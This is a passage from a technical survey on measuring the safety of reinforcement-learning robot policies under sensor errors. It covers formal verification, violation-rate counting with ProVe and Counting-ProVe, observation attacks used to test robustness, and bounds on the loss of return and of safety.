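because two actions that are both close to a third must be close to each other. With $L_T$ = 0.01, the actions in such pairs of states differ by at most 0.14 in root-mean-square terms. The theorem covers only states that share a successor. Extending it to all neighbouring states, including those that a sensor error might suggest but the robot never visits, requires the further assumption that nearby states usually lead to overlapping sets of next states. Ahn and colleagues present that step as a hypothesis, which their experiments supported on the tasks they tried.

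## Measuring what share of the inputs leads to unsafe actions

To measure danger directly, a tester specifies which actions are unsafe in which situations, then computes the share of the input range for which the policy chooses an unsafe action. Slopes and flip rates measure how much an action changes, but not whether the new action is dangerous.

### Verification queries

A verification query combines a network $f$ with a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. A verifier then determines whether

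$$\exists\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y.$$

For the Turtlebot, $X$ could contain every observation in which the beam ahead reads between 13.5 and 18.5 cm, with the other eight inputs anywhere in their range. The forbidden outputs are those in which forward has the highest score, because a 5 cm move would hit the obstacle. If an input in $X$ produces a forbidden output, the query is *satisfiable* (SAT), and the verifier returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is *unsatisfiable* (UNSAT), and the policy never drives forward in $X$.

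The region can also be a small box around one observation, such as all readings within 2 cm of it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a safety query over such a box can amount to a test of robustness to perturbations at that observation. They also stress that the query covers one decision at a time, so a policy can pass at every step and still eventually cause a collision. Guarantees over many steps also need a model of the robot's motion.

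A satisfiable query proves that a violation exists but does not show how common violations are. A policy that fails only in a tiny area around the counterexample gets the same answer as one that fails across half the region. Nearly all of Amir and colleagues' Turtlebot policies got that answer, so it would hardly help an engineer choose among them.

### From an answer to a percentage

*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) introduced a *violation rate* and a complementary *safe rate* to fill this gap. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, then defined the underlying task as a counting problem. Instead of asking whether a violating input exists, they ask how many there are:

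$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}|}{|X|}.$$

The bars stand for the number of points if the inputs are rounded to a fixed number of digits, and for volume if the inputs are continuous. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, the Violation Rate has no units. Switching the lidar from metres to centimetres multiplies both volumes by the same factor, so the rate stays the same.

The *Adversarial Rate* is the same ratio computed on perturbed observations. A tester can compute it separately for many subregions to map where the policy is vulnerable.

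### How ProVe computes the rate

In 2021, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented ProVe, a program that computes the Violation Rate by cutting the region into pieces. (Their paper uses SAT for a rule that holds, the opposite of the convention above.)

Consider a toy policy with two inputs that run from 0 to 1. The first, $x_1$, is the beam ahead, rescaled to cover only the dangerous range, and $x_2$ is the beam to the left. The policy scores forward as $4x_1$ and left as $1.3 + 0.5x_2$, and forward is forbidden. ProVe works as follows:

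1. **Propagate.** Compute the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, layer by layer. A positive weight carries the lower limit of an input to the lower limit of the result, while a negative weight swaps the limits. Here forward ranges from 0 to 4 and left from 1.3 to 1.8.
2. **Compare.** If forward's lowest score is above left's highest, every input in the piece violates the rule. If forward's highest score is below left's lowest, every input is safe. If the ranges overlap, the piece is undecided.
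3. **Split.** Cut each undecided piece in half along one input and return to the first step.
4. **Sum.** Stop when no piece is undecided or the pieces reach a chosen minimum size, and add up the volumes of the violating pieces.

The table shows the result after splitting $x_1$ at 0.5 and 0.25, then cutting the remaining undecided strip into four.

| Piece | Share of region | Forward | Left | Result |
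|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 2 to 4 | 1.3 to 1.8 | violation |
| $x_1$ from 0 to 0.25 | 25% | 0 to 1 | 1.3 to 1.8 | safe |
| $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.375, $x_2$ from 0.5 to 1 | 6.25% | 1 to 1.5 | 1.55 to 1.8 | safe |
| The other three pieces | 18.75% | overlaps left | overlaps forward | undecided |

The Violation Rate is therefore between 50% and 68.75%. In this simple case, algebra gives the exact value, 61.25%, and further splits would narrow the range around it.

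Splitting also reduces an error in the first step, where interval propagation treats each unit as if it could reach its limits independently of the others. In the hand-worked network from the previous section, the action equals $x_1 - x_2$ when both units are active. If both inputs range from 1 to 1.1, the action stays between −0.1 and 0.1, but each unit ranges from 3 to 3.3, so interval arithmetic gives −0.3 to 0.3. Halving the width of the piece halves this overestimate.

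The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the depth of splitting. ProVe manages this by processing many pieces in parallel on a graphics card and setting a minimum piece size. For a Turtlebot 3, Corsi and colleagues set that size to the precision of the lidar. On 15 standard rules for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 for Neurify, an earlier verifier. ProVe was slower on four of the easier rules, where loading data onto the graphics card took much of the time.

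### Why exact counting does not scale

Finding a single violating input is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting all violating inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting every solution of a logical formula. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether each piece of the input space contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the method splits the piece. On a toy network with two inputs rounded to two decimals, the method found 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

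On networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took more than three hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five, which is still fewer than the Turtlebot policy's nine.

*Counting-ProVe*, an approximate method from the same paper, estimates the count from small samples of the region:

1. Collect some violating inputs by random sampling and find their median along one input.
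2. Cut the region at the median, so that about half of the violations lie on each side.
3. Keep one side at random, with equal chances, and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, then scale the result back up.

After $s$ cuts, let $v$ be the piece's share of the original volume and $\mathrm{VR}_{\text{piece}}$ the rate inside it. The estimate is

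$$\widehat{\mathrm{VR}} = 2^{\,s-\beta}\; v\; \mathrm{VR}_{\text{piece}},$$

where β is a small safety factor. Suppose that two cuts leave 10% of the volume and that 30% of this piece violates the rule. With β = 0.02, the estimate is $2^{1.98} \times 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 11.8%.

The guarantee holds even if the cuts are badly placed. Each violating input survives $s$ coin tosses with probability $2^{-s}$, so multiplying by $2^s$ gives the correct rate on average. The factor $2^{-\beta}$ lowers the average to slightly below the true rate, which limits the chance of an overestimate to $2^{-\beta}$. Counting-ProVe repeats the procedure $t$ times and keeps the lowest estimate, which exceeds the true rate only if all $t$ estimates do. With β = 0.02 and $t$ = 350, this happens with probability at most $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit for the Violation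 Rate.

For a two-input network with an exact rate of 20.78%, the method gave an interval of 19.7% to 22.6%. It also produced intervals for networks with five inputs in about two hours and ten inputs in about five hours.

Low violation rates are hard to estimate precisely. One ACAS Xu rule fails on 34 of the system's 45 networks, and the interval for one of these networks ran from 0.45% to 5.01%. Part of this width comes from setting β = 0.02, which lowers the estimated share of safe inputs by 1.4% on average, so the upper limit averages at least 1.4% even for a policy with no violations. A smaller β reduces that floor but needs proportionally more runs. Random sampling also finds few violating inputs when they are rare, so the cuts become poorly balanced. Estimates below about 1% therefore need ProVe or an exact verifier such as Marabou.

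A related method, ε-ProVe, lists the safe pieces instead of only counting them, so engineers know where they can trust the policy. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) made it fast by testing random points in each piece instead of computing strict limits. If 1,000 random points in a piece are all safe, engineers can be 99% confident that at least 99.5% of the piece is safe. A piece listed as safe can therefore still contain a small unsafe region.

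### Violations that ordinary testing missed

Two of ProVe's creators and two colleagues used it to examine policies that had passed ordinary tests. In the first task, an agent had to reach a target on a grid without entering a cell with an obstacle. The policy received eight inputs: the agent's position with random noise added, readings from four sensors that detect obstacles in neighbouring cells, and the target's position. The safety rule was that the agent must never move towards a detected obstacle. Because moves are deterministic and the rule covers every possible collision, an Adversarial Rate of zero would prove that the agent cannot collide.

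The team trained 25 policies with PPO, five from each of five random seeds, and tested each for about 120,000 actions. None collided, but ProVe found violating inputs for every seed. The team then started the agent in states close to those inputs and measured how often it collided, which they call the *Adversarial Collision Rate*.

The second task was navigation with a simulated TurtleBot 4, which had 15 lidar beams and continuous speed and steering commands. The team repeated this task with TD3 to test whether the problem was specific to PPO.

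| Task and algorithm | Collisions in ordinary tests | Adversarial Rate | Collisions from starts near violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Robot navigation, PPO | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Robot navigation, TD3 | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

Verification thus found weaknesses that had consequences in simulation and that random testing had missed or rarely found. The last column does not estimate the risk in normal use, because the testers deliberately chose dangerous starting states.

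The grid policies also succeeded less often than the description suggests. The team states that it kept only policies with a success rate of at least 95%, but its table lists averages between 91% and 95% for the five seeds. The runs that neither succeeded nor collided ended in endless loops.

In the navigation experiment, the danger near violating inputs came mainly from the individual policy and not from difficult places, such as narrow gaps, where any policy would collide more often. The team started four other PPO policies near the first policy's violating inputs, and they collided in 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as in ordinary tests. Near their own violating inputs, they collided in 17% to 21% of runs. Korkmaz found, in contrast, that some sensitive directions carry over between policies trained on video games. However, policies can share a sensitive direction without having violating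 inputs in the same locations, and the robot experiment used far fewer inputs.

Among the four TD3 policies, a higher Adversarial Rate always went with more collisions near the violating inputs. The five PPO policies showed no clear relation. The one with the lowest rate, 0.8%, collided in 19% of these runs, and the one with the highest, 2.8%, collided in 21%, so a small violating region can be about as dangerous as a larger one once the robot is next to it.

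### Unsafe regions move during training

The team also mapped the violating inputs of grid policies at updates 440, 460, 480 and 500, after performance had levelled off. In these maps, the value for one cell near the lower left fell from 0.055 to 0.025, while the value for another on the right edge rose from 0.002 to 0.023. Policies trained from different seeds also had different maps, despite similar success rates.

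An Adversarial Rate applies only to the exact weights that the verifier checked, so engineers have to measure it again after even a few more training updates. Unsafe regions can also move during training, which makes repair harder because extra training on one region can create another elsewhere.

Larger networks had higher rates. The table shows averages for the four best policies of each size, with the spread the team reported.

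| Hidden layers and units per layer | Grid | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 | 0.09 ± 0.04% | 1.69 ± 1.35% |
| 4 layers of 128 | 0.12 ± 0.01% | 2.14 ± 1.03% |
| 4 layers of 256 | 0.17 ± 0.03% | 2.52 ± 1.58% |
| 6 layers of 256 | 0.20 ± 0.03% | 4.59 ± 0.73% |

The trend is clear on the grid, but in navigation the first three averages lie well within each other's spread and only the largest network stands out. Some steps in the table change depth and width together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. It still supports choosing the smallest network that performs the task well, and smaller networks are also easier to verify. The activation function had no consistent effect. Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had the lowest rate on the grid and the highest in navigation.

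### Volume is not frequency

All of these rates weight inputs by volume, so an observation that occurs once a year counts as much as one that occurs every second. Corsi and colleagues describe the Violation Rate as an upper bound on the actual probability of failure, citing a cart-pole policy that rarely visited its violating states during 10,000 episodes. But the bound does not hold in general. If 1% of the region violates the rule but the robot spends 10% of its time in that 1%, the probability of an unsafe action is ten times the Violation Rate.

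A limit on how unevenly the observations are distributed would repair the claim. If no part of the region is more than $c$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, the probability of a violation is at most $c \times \mathrm{VR}$. With $c$ = 50 and $\mathrm{VR}$ = 0.08%, the bound is 4%. Finding $c$ requires information about how the robot will be used. For this reason, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) distinguishes the volume of the region it could not certify, which its verifier measures, from the rate at which a safety override intervenes, which depends on how often the policy visits that region.

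On the grid, the volume of violating inputs overstated the risk. If an obstacle had stood next to the agent in only a tenth of its 120,000 steps, and violating inputs had occurred in proportion to their volume, a rate of 0.05% would have produced about six violations per policy. None of the 25 policies collided. One possible reason is that the noise, which the team describes as Gaussian, places most readings near the centre of a cell, whereas the Adversarial Rate gives the edges equal weight.

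In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how much this weighting can matter. Their policies had an internal memory, and most conceivable memory contents never arise in operation. They trained a classifier to recognise the contents that can arise, then compared violation rates with and without this filter.

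| Grid size | All memory contents | Only contents that can arise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The filter lowered the figures and also changed the ranking of the policies. Those for the smallest grid appeared to be the worst without the filter, but those for the middle grid were by far the worst with it. Volume can therefore mislead even when it is used only to rank policies. The filter removes impossible cases but does not weight the remaining ones by how often they occur.

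### The rate depends on the rules and the region

A Violation Rate counts only violations of rules that someone has written down. A few rules cover every collision on the grid, but not in robot navigation, where the outcome of an action also depends on obstacles that the sensors miss and on how the robot moves.

Even simple rules can be informative. Corsi and colleagues compared six aircraft policies that all earned the maximum reward, using two rules: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. As the Violation Rate fell from about 50% to 5% across these policies, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.2% to 0.7%. They estimated collisions by comparing the policies' actions with the correct ones in a set of critical situations, rather than simulating full encounters. Another policy satisfied all 15 standard ACAS rules but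 still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, so a Violation Rate of zero does not rule out accidents.

The choice of input region also changes the rate. If a Turtlebot policy drives into obstacles only when the target is within 18° of straight ahead, a query covering all 360° gives a tenth of the rate of a query restricted to those 36°. Published rates are hard to compare unless they use the same rules and input ranges.

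For perturbations, the region also determines what counts as small. In the grid experiment, position errors could reach half a cell in either direction on both axes. The permitted range was therefore one cell wide, or an eighth of the width of the mapped arena, which matches the policy's training noise. The team chose this range so that each cell of the map would correspond to one region of inputs, and acknowledges that adding noise to a grid is somewhat artificial. The result shows that policies can fail within their ordinary noise range, but it provides no evidence about much smaller errors.

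### A parking agent under noise

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou to a policy that parks a simulated Audi e-tron. Five times per second, the policy receives 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals, along with the four previous sets of readings. It outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse. It parks successfully in 96% of attempts.

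The team took one observation from each of three successful manoeuvres and defined two dangerous output combinations for each observation. One was accelerating hard to the left between two parked cars, with the throttle at 0.9 or more and the steering at −0.75 or less. A throttle of 0.89 with the same steering would therefore count as safe.

All six queries were unsatisfiable on the clean readings. The team then generated 1,000 noisy versions of the lidar signal for each test and ran Marabou on each version. With Gaussian noise, up to 11% of the noisy versions led to the hard left acceleration. In most tests, violations first rose with the noise level and then fell, because the car increasingly stayed where it was. Standing still is often safe in a car park and gives the system time to hand over to the driver, but it could be dangerous on a road. The noise was also large for inputs that normally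 run from −1 to 1. In the test with hard left acceleration, violations began to fall at an intensity of about 0.6.

Unlike a Violation Rate, these percentages weight errors by how likely they are under the chosen noise. But each query covered a single fixed input, so running the network once would give the same answer. Bellotti and colleagues leave queries over whole ranges of input to future work, so they would have missed a dangerous reading between the random draws.

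## Measuring the loss of return and safety under perturbed observations

A Violation Rate describes single decisions. To find out what sensor errors cost over a whole episode, a tester runs the policy in closed loop, alters its observation at every step and compares the return with that of undisturbed runs. The figure to find is the largest loss that any adversary within the budget can cause:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = J(\pi) - \min_{\nu} J(\pi\circ\nu).$$

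$J(\pi)$ is the average return with correct observations, and $J(\pi\circ\nu)$ is the average return when the policy acts on the readings that adversary $\nu$ supplies. Nobody can exactly compute the minimum of $J(\pi\circ\nu)$ over all allowed adversaries for a neural network that controls a walking robot. Testers therefore fix the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, run several searches of increasing strength and report the lowest return they find.

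### From random noise to a learned adversary

The first test adds random noise, drawn uniformly from the perturbation budget, to the observation at every step. It requires no search and provides the baseline for the stronger attacks.

A *critic-based* search uses a learned value function to choose the false reading. If the training algorithm produced an action-value function $Q$, the search minimises $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$ to find the reading $\hat s$ that leads to the worst action in the true state $s$. PPO learns only the value of states, $V$, so testers often minimise $V(\hat s)$ instead. Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that this is the wrong quantity. For the Turtlebot, a reading of 14 cm ahead has a low value because a collision seems close, but it makes the robot turn away, which does little harm if the path is actually clear.

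The *maximal action difference* (MAD) search uses no critic and looks for the reading that changes the action distribution most, measured by KL divergence, whether or not the new action is worse. *Robust Sarsa* trains a new critic for the finished policy, with a penalty that keeps the critic's estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly.

These searches all treat each step separately, whereas a *learned adversary* can plan a sequence of errors. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used the fact that finding the worst case for a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary sees the true state, chooses the false reading as its action, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train it without access to the policy's weights. Zhang and colleagues compared the searches on four simulated robots that earn reward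 mainly for moving forward. The table gives average total reward over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO policies, with L-infinity budgets on rescaled inputs.

| Robot | ε | No error | Random | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
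| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The measured loss depends heavily on how the tester searches for perturbations. Random noise reduces the HalfCheetah's reward by 23%, MAD reduces it by 74%, and the learned adversary makes the robot run backwards. Using gradients does not guarantee a strong search, since the critic-based search did less damage than random noise on two of the four robots.

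### Why the true worst case can be lower

A search for the perturbations that most reduce a policy's return may miss the worst case. The lowest return it finds is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case return, and the loss calculated from it is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

One policy that seems to appear in both of Zhang and colleagues' papers shows how much the measured loss can depend on the attack. It controls the Walker2d and was trained with SA-PPO, a variant of PPO that penalises changes of action under perturbation. With unperturbed observations, it earns a reward of 4,487. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 2,076 at ε = 0.05 by combining robust Sarsa with MAD. The learned adversary they trained a year later reduced it only to 2,908. This adversary is optimal in theory, but in practice it is a neural network that may stop improving early. Running only the newer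 attack would have overestimated the policy's worst-case reward by at least 800 points.

No single search always finds the largest loss. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen and colleagues used MAD alongside PA-AD, a learned adversary that first picks a harmful action and then finds a reading that triggers it. PA-AD was usually stronger, but on a HalfCheetah policy from another robust training method, with ε = 0.10, MAD reduced discounted return by 8.8 points and PA-AD by only 3.0. Testers therefore run the full range of searches and vary each one's settings. For their most heavily tested policies, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported the lowest return across hundreds of adversaries.

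Taking the lowest of many noisy averages introduces a small error in the other direction. If returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 across episodes, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of 141. Among 100 equally harmful adversaries, the lowest average would typically be about 350 points too low by chance. Running the chosen adversary again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

When a problem has few enough states, the tester can compute the exact worst case instead of searching for it. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly updating each state's value using the most harmful permitted reading makes the values converge to that worst case. A robot with continuous sensor readings has too many states for this method.

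### What the value bound says at γ = 0.99

A bound from the other side would have to come from a proof. The best known one, also by Zhang and colleagues, limits the loss by how far perturbations can shift the action probabilities:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big] \le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

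$V_\pi$ is the value with correct observations, $\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}$ is the value under the worst adversary, TV is total variation, and $\max|R|$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step. For γ = 0.99, the fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so α is 19,802 times $\max|R|$.

No policy can lose that much. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return lies between −100 and +100 times $\max|R|$, so the loss is at most 200 times $\max|R|$, or 100 times if rewards are never negative. The bound says something new only if

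$$\mathrm{TV} < \frac{200}{19{,}802} \approx 1.0\%,$$

or about 0.5% with non-negative rewards. The constant is so large because it allows for a world in which one wrong action ruins everything that follows. Such an action costs up to 200 times $\max|R|$, and the discounted episode offers about 100 occasions for it, which makes roughly 20,000. A shorter horizon helps a lot. For γ = 0.9, α is 182, the largest possible loss is 20, and the threshold rises to 11%.

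Few policies keep the total variation below 1%. In the softmax example with λ = 1, where forward scored 0.03 above left and an error reversed the difference, the total variation was 1.5%, which exceeds this limit. A policy that always takes the top-scoring action has a total variation of 100% if any permitted perturbation changes its action in any state. For a speed command drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, a total variation of 1% corresponds to a shift of 0.0125 in the mean. If the mean changes with the lidar reading at a slope of 27 per metre, a lidar error of half a millimetre is enough to cause that shift.

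The bound also takes the maximum over all states, including those the robot never visits. It is less useful for calculating how much a given policy can lose than as a reason to penalise changes in the action distribution during training, which is what Zhang and colleagues used it for.

### Budgets derived from a tolerated loss

Both the ladder and the bound take ε as given, but engineers often know how much loss is acceptable and not how much sensor error is. Chen and colleagues' method, PD-NUUS (Performance-Degradation Non-Uniform Uncertainty Set), starts from the acceptable loss. It takes a tolerance β, in units of discounted return, and sets a separate perturbation limit for each input in each state.

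Their tests with constant offsets on the Hopper showed that the same error can ruin performance on one input and do no harm on another. Which inputs matter most also depends on the size of the error. For offsets of up to 0.3, errors in the torso's height did the most damage. An offset of 0.2 on the torso's angular velocity reduced the reward by only 4%, but an offset of 0.4 reduced it by 88%, so a test at 0.2 alone would have classed that input as harmless.

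Ideally, PD-NUUS would find the largest budgets for which the worst adversary costs at most β. That calculation would need the states the robot visits while under perturbation, which depend on the perturbation itself. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the loss on the states the undisturbed policy visits and add a penalty for changes in the action distribution, since these are what take the robot elsewhere. They then approximate the effect of a small error by a quadratic function. The result is a formula that the tester can evaluate at every step:

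$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

The budget for input $i$ is $r_i(s)$. The term $g_i(s)$ is the rate at which the estimated value of the policy's behaviour changes with that input, $M_i(s)$ measures the curvature and grows with the input's influence on the action, and κ is a common constant that increases with β. Suppose a policy has two inputs, with $g = 0$ and $M$ equal to 4 and 40 in every state. In that case

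$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\gamma)\beta}{\sum_i 1/M_i}}.$$

With β = 20 and γ = 0.99, κ is 1.21, so the budgets are 0.30 for the first input and 0.03 for the second. Lowering the tolerance to 5 halves both budgets.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with four training algorithms. One was ordinary PPO, and the other three were designed for robustness: SA-PPO, ATLA-PPO (which trains against a learned adversary) and WocaR-PPO (which estimates worst-case returns during training). The table shows the results for the HalfCheetah robot. Each entry after the clean return is the largest loss of discounted return that any of four searches (random noise, critic-based, MAD and PA-AD) found.

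| Algorithm | Clean return | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 84.8 | 253.5 | 399.2 | 3.9 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 32.6 | 102.0 | 259.1 | 1.5 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 44.4 | 5.8 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

With a uniform budget of ε = 0.10, PPO lost 253.5 of its 421.5 points and SA-PPO lost at most 1.4. This budget is therefore a severe test of PPO but barely tests SA-PPO. With budgets set by β, the four policies' losses are much closer, and only one entry exceeds its tolerance.

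Across all robots, algorithms and four values of β, the largest loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 of 48 settings (77%) and within 1.25 times the tolerance in 41 (85%). Seven of the 11 failures were on the Walker2d, and five were at β = 40, the largest tolerance. At β = 40, SA-PPO lost 128 points on the Walker2d and ATLA-PPO lost 128 on the Hopper, both far above the tolerance. The quadratic approximation was least accurate when the budgets were large, as expected, because it describes small errors.

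Searches can miss the worst case, so 77% is an optimistic estimate of how often the true loss stays within β. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed β, but it contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million for γ = 0.99. Even if no action is more than one point better or worse than the policy's average, the limit for their PPO Hopper is 3.3 million points, against a clean return of 269. Control over the loss is therefore an experimental finding, and it depends on the weight of the penalty for changed actions, which they chose separately for each robot and algorithm. At β = 20, PPO on the HalfCheetah lost 17 points with the penalty and 285 without it.

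*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* addresses the same question for a different class of problem and provides a guarantee. It covers policies with finite memory in a known model with finitely many states and observations. The worst-case value cannot rise as the permitted deviation in the sensor's probabilities grows, so an algorithm can approximate the largest acceptable deviation by repeatedly halving the search interval. If the value is acceptable at a deviation of 0.1 but too low at 0.2, the algorithm tests 0.15 next. The method handled models with tens of thousands of states, but it does not apply to neural networks that take continuous sensor values as input.

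### Falling over late

A robot can fall even when its loss of discounted return stays within the set tolerance. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, and an error makes it fall after 400 of 1,000 steps. Its undiscounted return drops from 1,000 to 400, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted return drops only from 100 to 98.2.

In the Hopper tests, discounted return understated the loss of total reward. With β = 40 and the PA-AD search, the WocaR-PPO policy lost 21.7 of 267.9 points of discounted return, well within the tolerance, but its total reward per episode fell by half, from 3,358 to 1,663. SA-PPO lost 12% of its discounted return and 63% of its total reward. Chen and colleagues list discounting as a limitation and suggest measuring average reward per step instead. Testers can also count falls directly when the machine must not fall.

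### Violations behind a good return

Even an undiscounted return does not measure safety if the reward leaves it out. Liu and colleagues explain why their simulated car earned more reward as its violations rose. No policy that satisfies the safety limit can earn more than the best such policy, so any policy that earns more must violate the limit. A search that *maximises* reward therefore pushes a well-trained safe policy towards violations, if the perturbation budget is large enough for the reward to rise.

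They compared this search with one that directly maximises the estimated safety cost and with an improved version of MAD that acts only in states where the estimated risk is high. Each table entry gives reward / cost for a policy trained without perturbations, where cost is the number of violations in an episode.

| Task | ε | No error | Improved MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
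| Car, run | 0.05 | 561 / 0.2 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone, run | 0.025 | 346 / 0 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant, run | 0.025 | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car, circle | 0.05 | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone, circle | 0.025 | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant, circle | 0.025 | 187 / 4.5 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

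In four of the six tasks, the maximum-reward search raised both figures, so a test based on return would have shown an improvement. In the car and drone circle tasks, the reward fell steeply, and the same test would have revealed a problem. The search was meant to raise the reward but failed in these tasks, probably because it relies on a critic that assumes correct readings from the next step onwards.

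The ordinary maximal action difference (MAD) attack, a standard tool for reducing return, often did not raise the safety cost at all. A robot that moves erratically may never reach the boundary or the speed limit. On the car's circle task, MAD caused fewer violations than random noise. A series of attacks designed to reduce return can therefore give false reassurance about safety, so a safety test needs at least one search for perturbations that raise the safety cost.

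Liu and colleagues also bound the damage. If perturbations can shift the action probabilities by at most a total variation of $L\varepsilon$, then a perturbation at a single step raises the expected discounted cost by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\,C_m\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $C_m$ is the largest cost per step and $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. They take the $p_s$ term as a reason to keep a distance from unsafe states. For γ = 0.99, though, the other term is 99 and $p_s$ is at most 1, so that distance hardly changes the bound. Their bound for errors throughout an episode runs into the same trouble as the one for return. With $C_m = 1$ and $p_s = 1$, it reaches 100, the largest discounted cost possible, when the total variation is only 0.25%.

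More recent work on controllers trained for safety has found similar results. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, found that small observation errors could raise violations on simulated cars and drones and in a driving simulator, even when the attacker had no access to the controller's network. The usual measure, episode cost, is the total number of violations in an episode, so an error that ends the episode early can reduce it. For example, suppose a drone normally violates a limit 5 times in 200 steps, a rate of 2.5%. If an error makes it violate the limit 4 times in 20 steps and then crash, the total falls to 4 but the rate rises to 20%. Fan and colleagues therefore report the rate per step and the share of episodes that end early alongside the total.

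### Worst-case tests when nobody attacks

Researchers disagree about how relevant worst-case results are to robots, vehicles and industrial plants, because most of these systems will never face an adversary that computes the most harmful sensor reading 50 times a second.

Zhang and colleagues' random-noise results are a better guide to ordinary sensor noise than their learned-adversary results, partly because random errors are very unlikely to resemble a worst-case attack. The Hopper has 11 inputs, and a worst-case search can push all of them to the limit of the perturbation budget in a coordinated pattern. Independent uniform errors would all come within 10% of that limit, each with the harmful sign, about once in $2\times10^{14}$ steps, though less extreme errors can also do damage.

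Focusing on the worst case can also lead to choosing the wrong policy. In those results, the SA-PPO policy for HalfCheetah scored 3,619 under random noise and 3,028 under the learned adversary, while the ordinary PPO policy scored 5,486 and −660. By average reward, PPO is the better choice unless the worst-case errors occur in more than a third of episodes. Average reward is a poor criterion, however, if a robot running backwards would hit someone.

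Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, argue that even real attackers rarely achieve the worst case, because they have to get past protected sensors and because the optimal perturbation is hard to learn. They propose to measure *regret*, which is the return lost over a series of episodes compared with the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu^t) - J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\big].$$

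Here $\nu^t$ is the perturbation that occurs in episode $t$ and $\pi^t$ is the policy used. Suppose policy A earns 100 with correct readings and 40 under attack, and policy B earns 70 and 60. B scores higher on a worst-case test. But if one episode in ten is under attack, A earns 940 over ten episodes and B earns 690, so always using B has a regret of 250.

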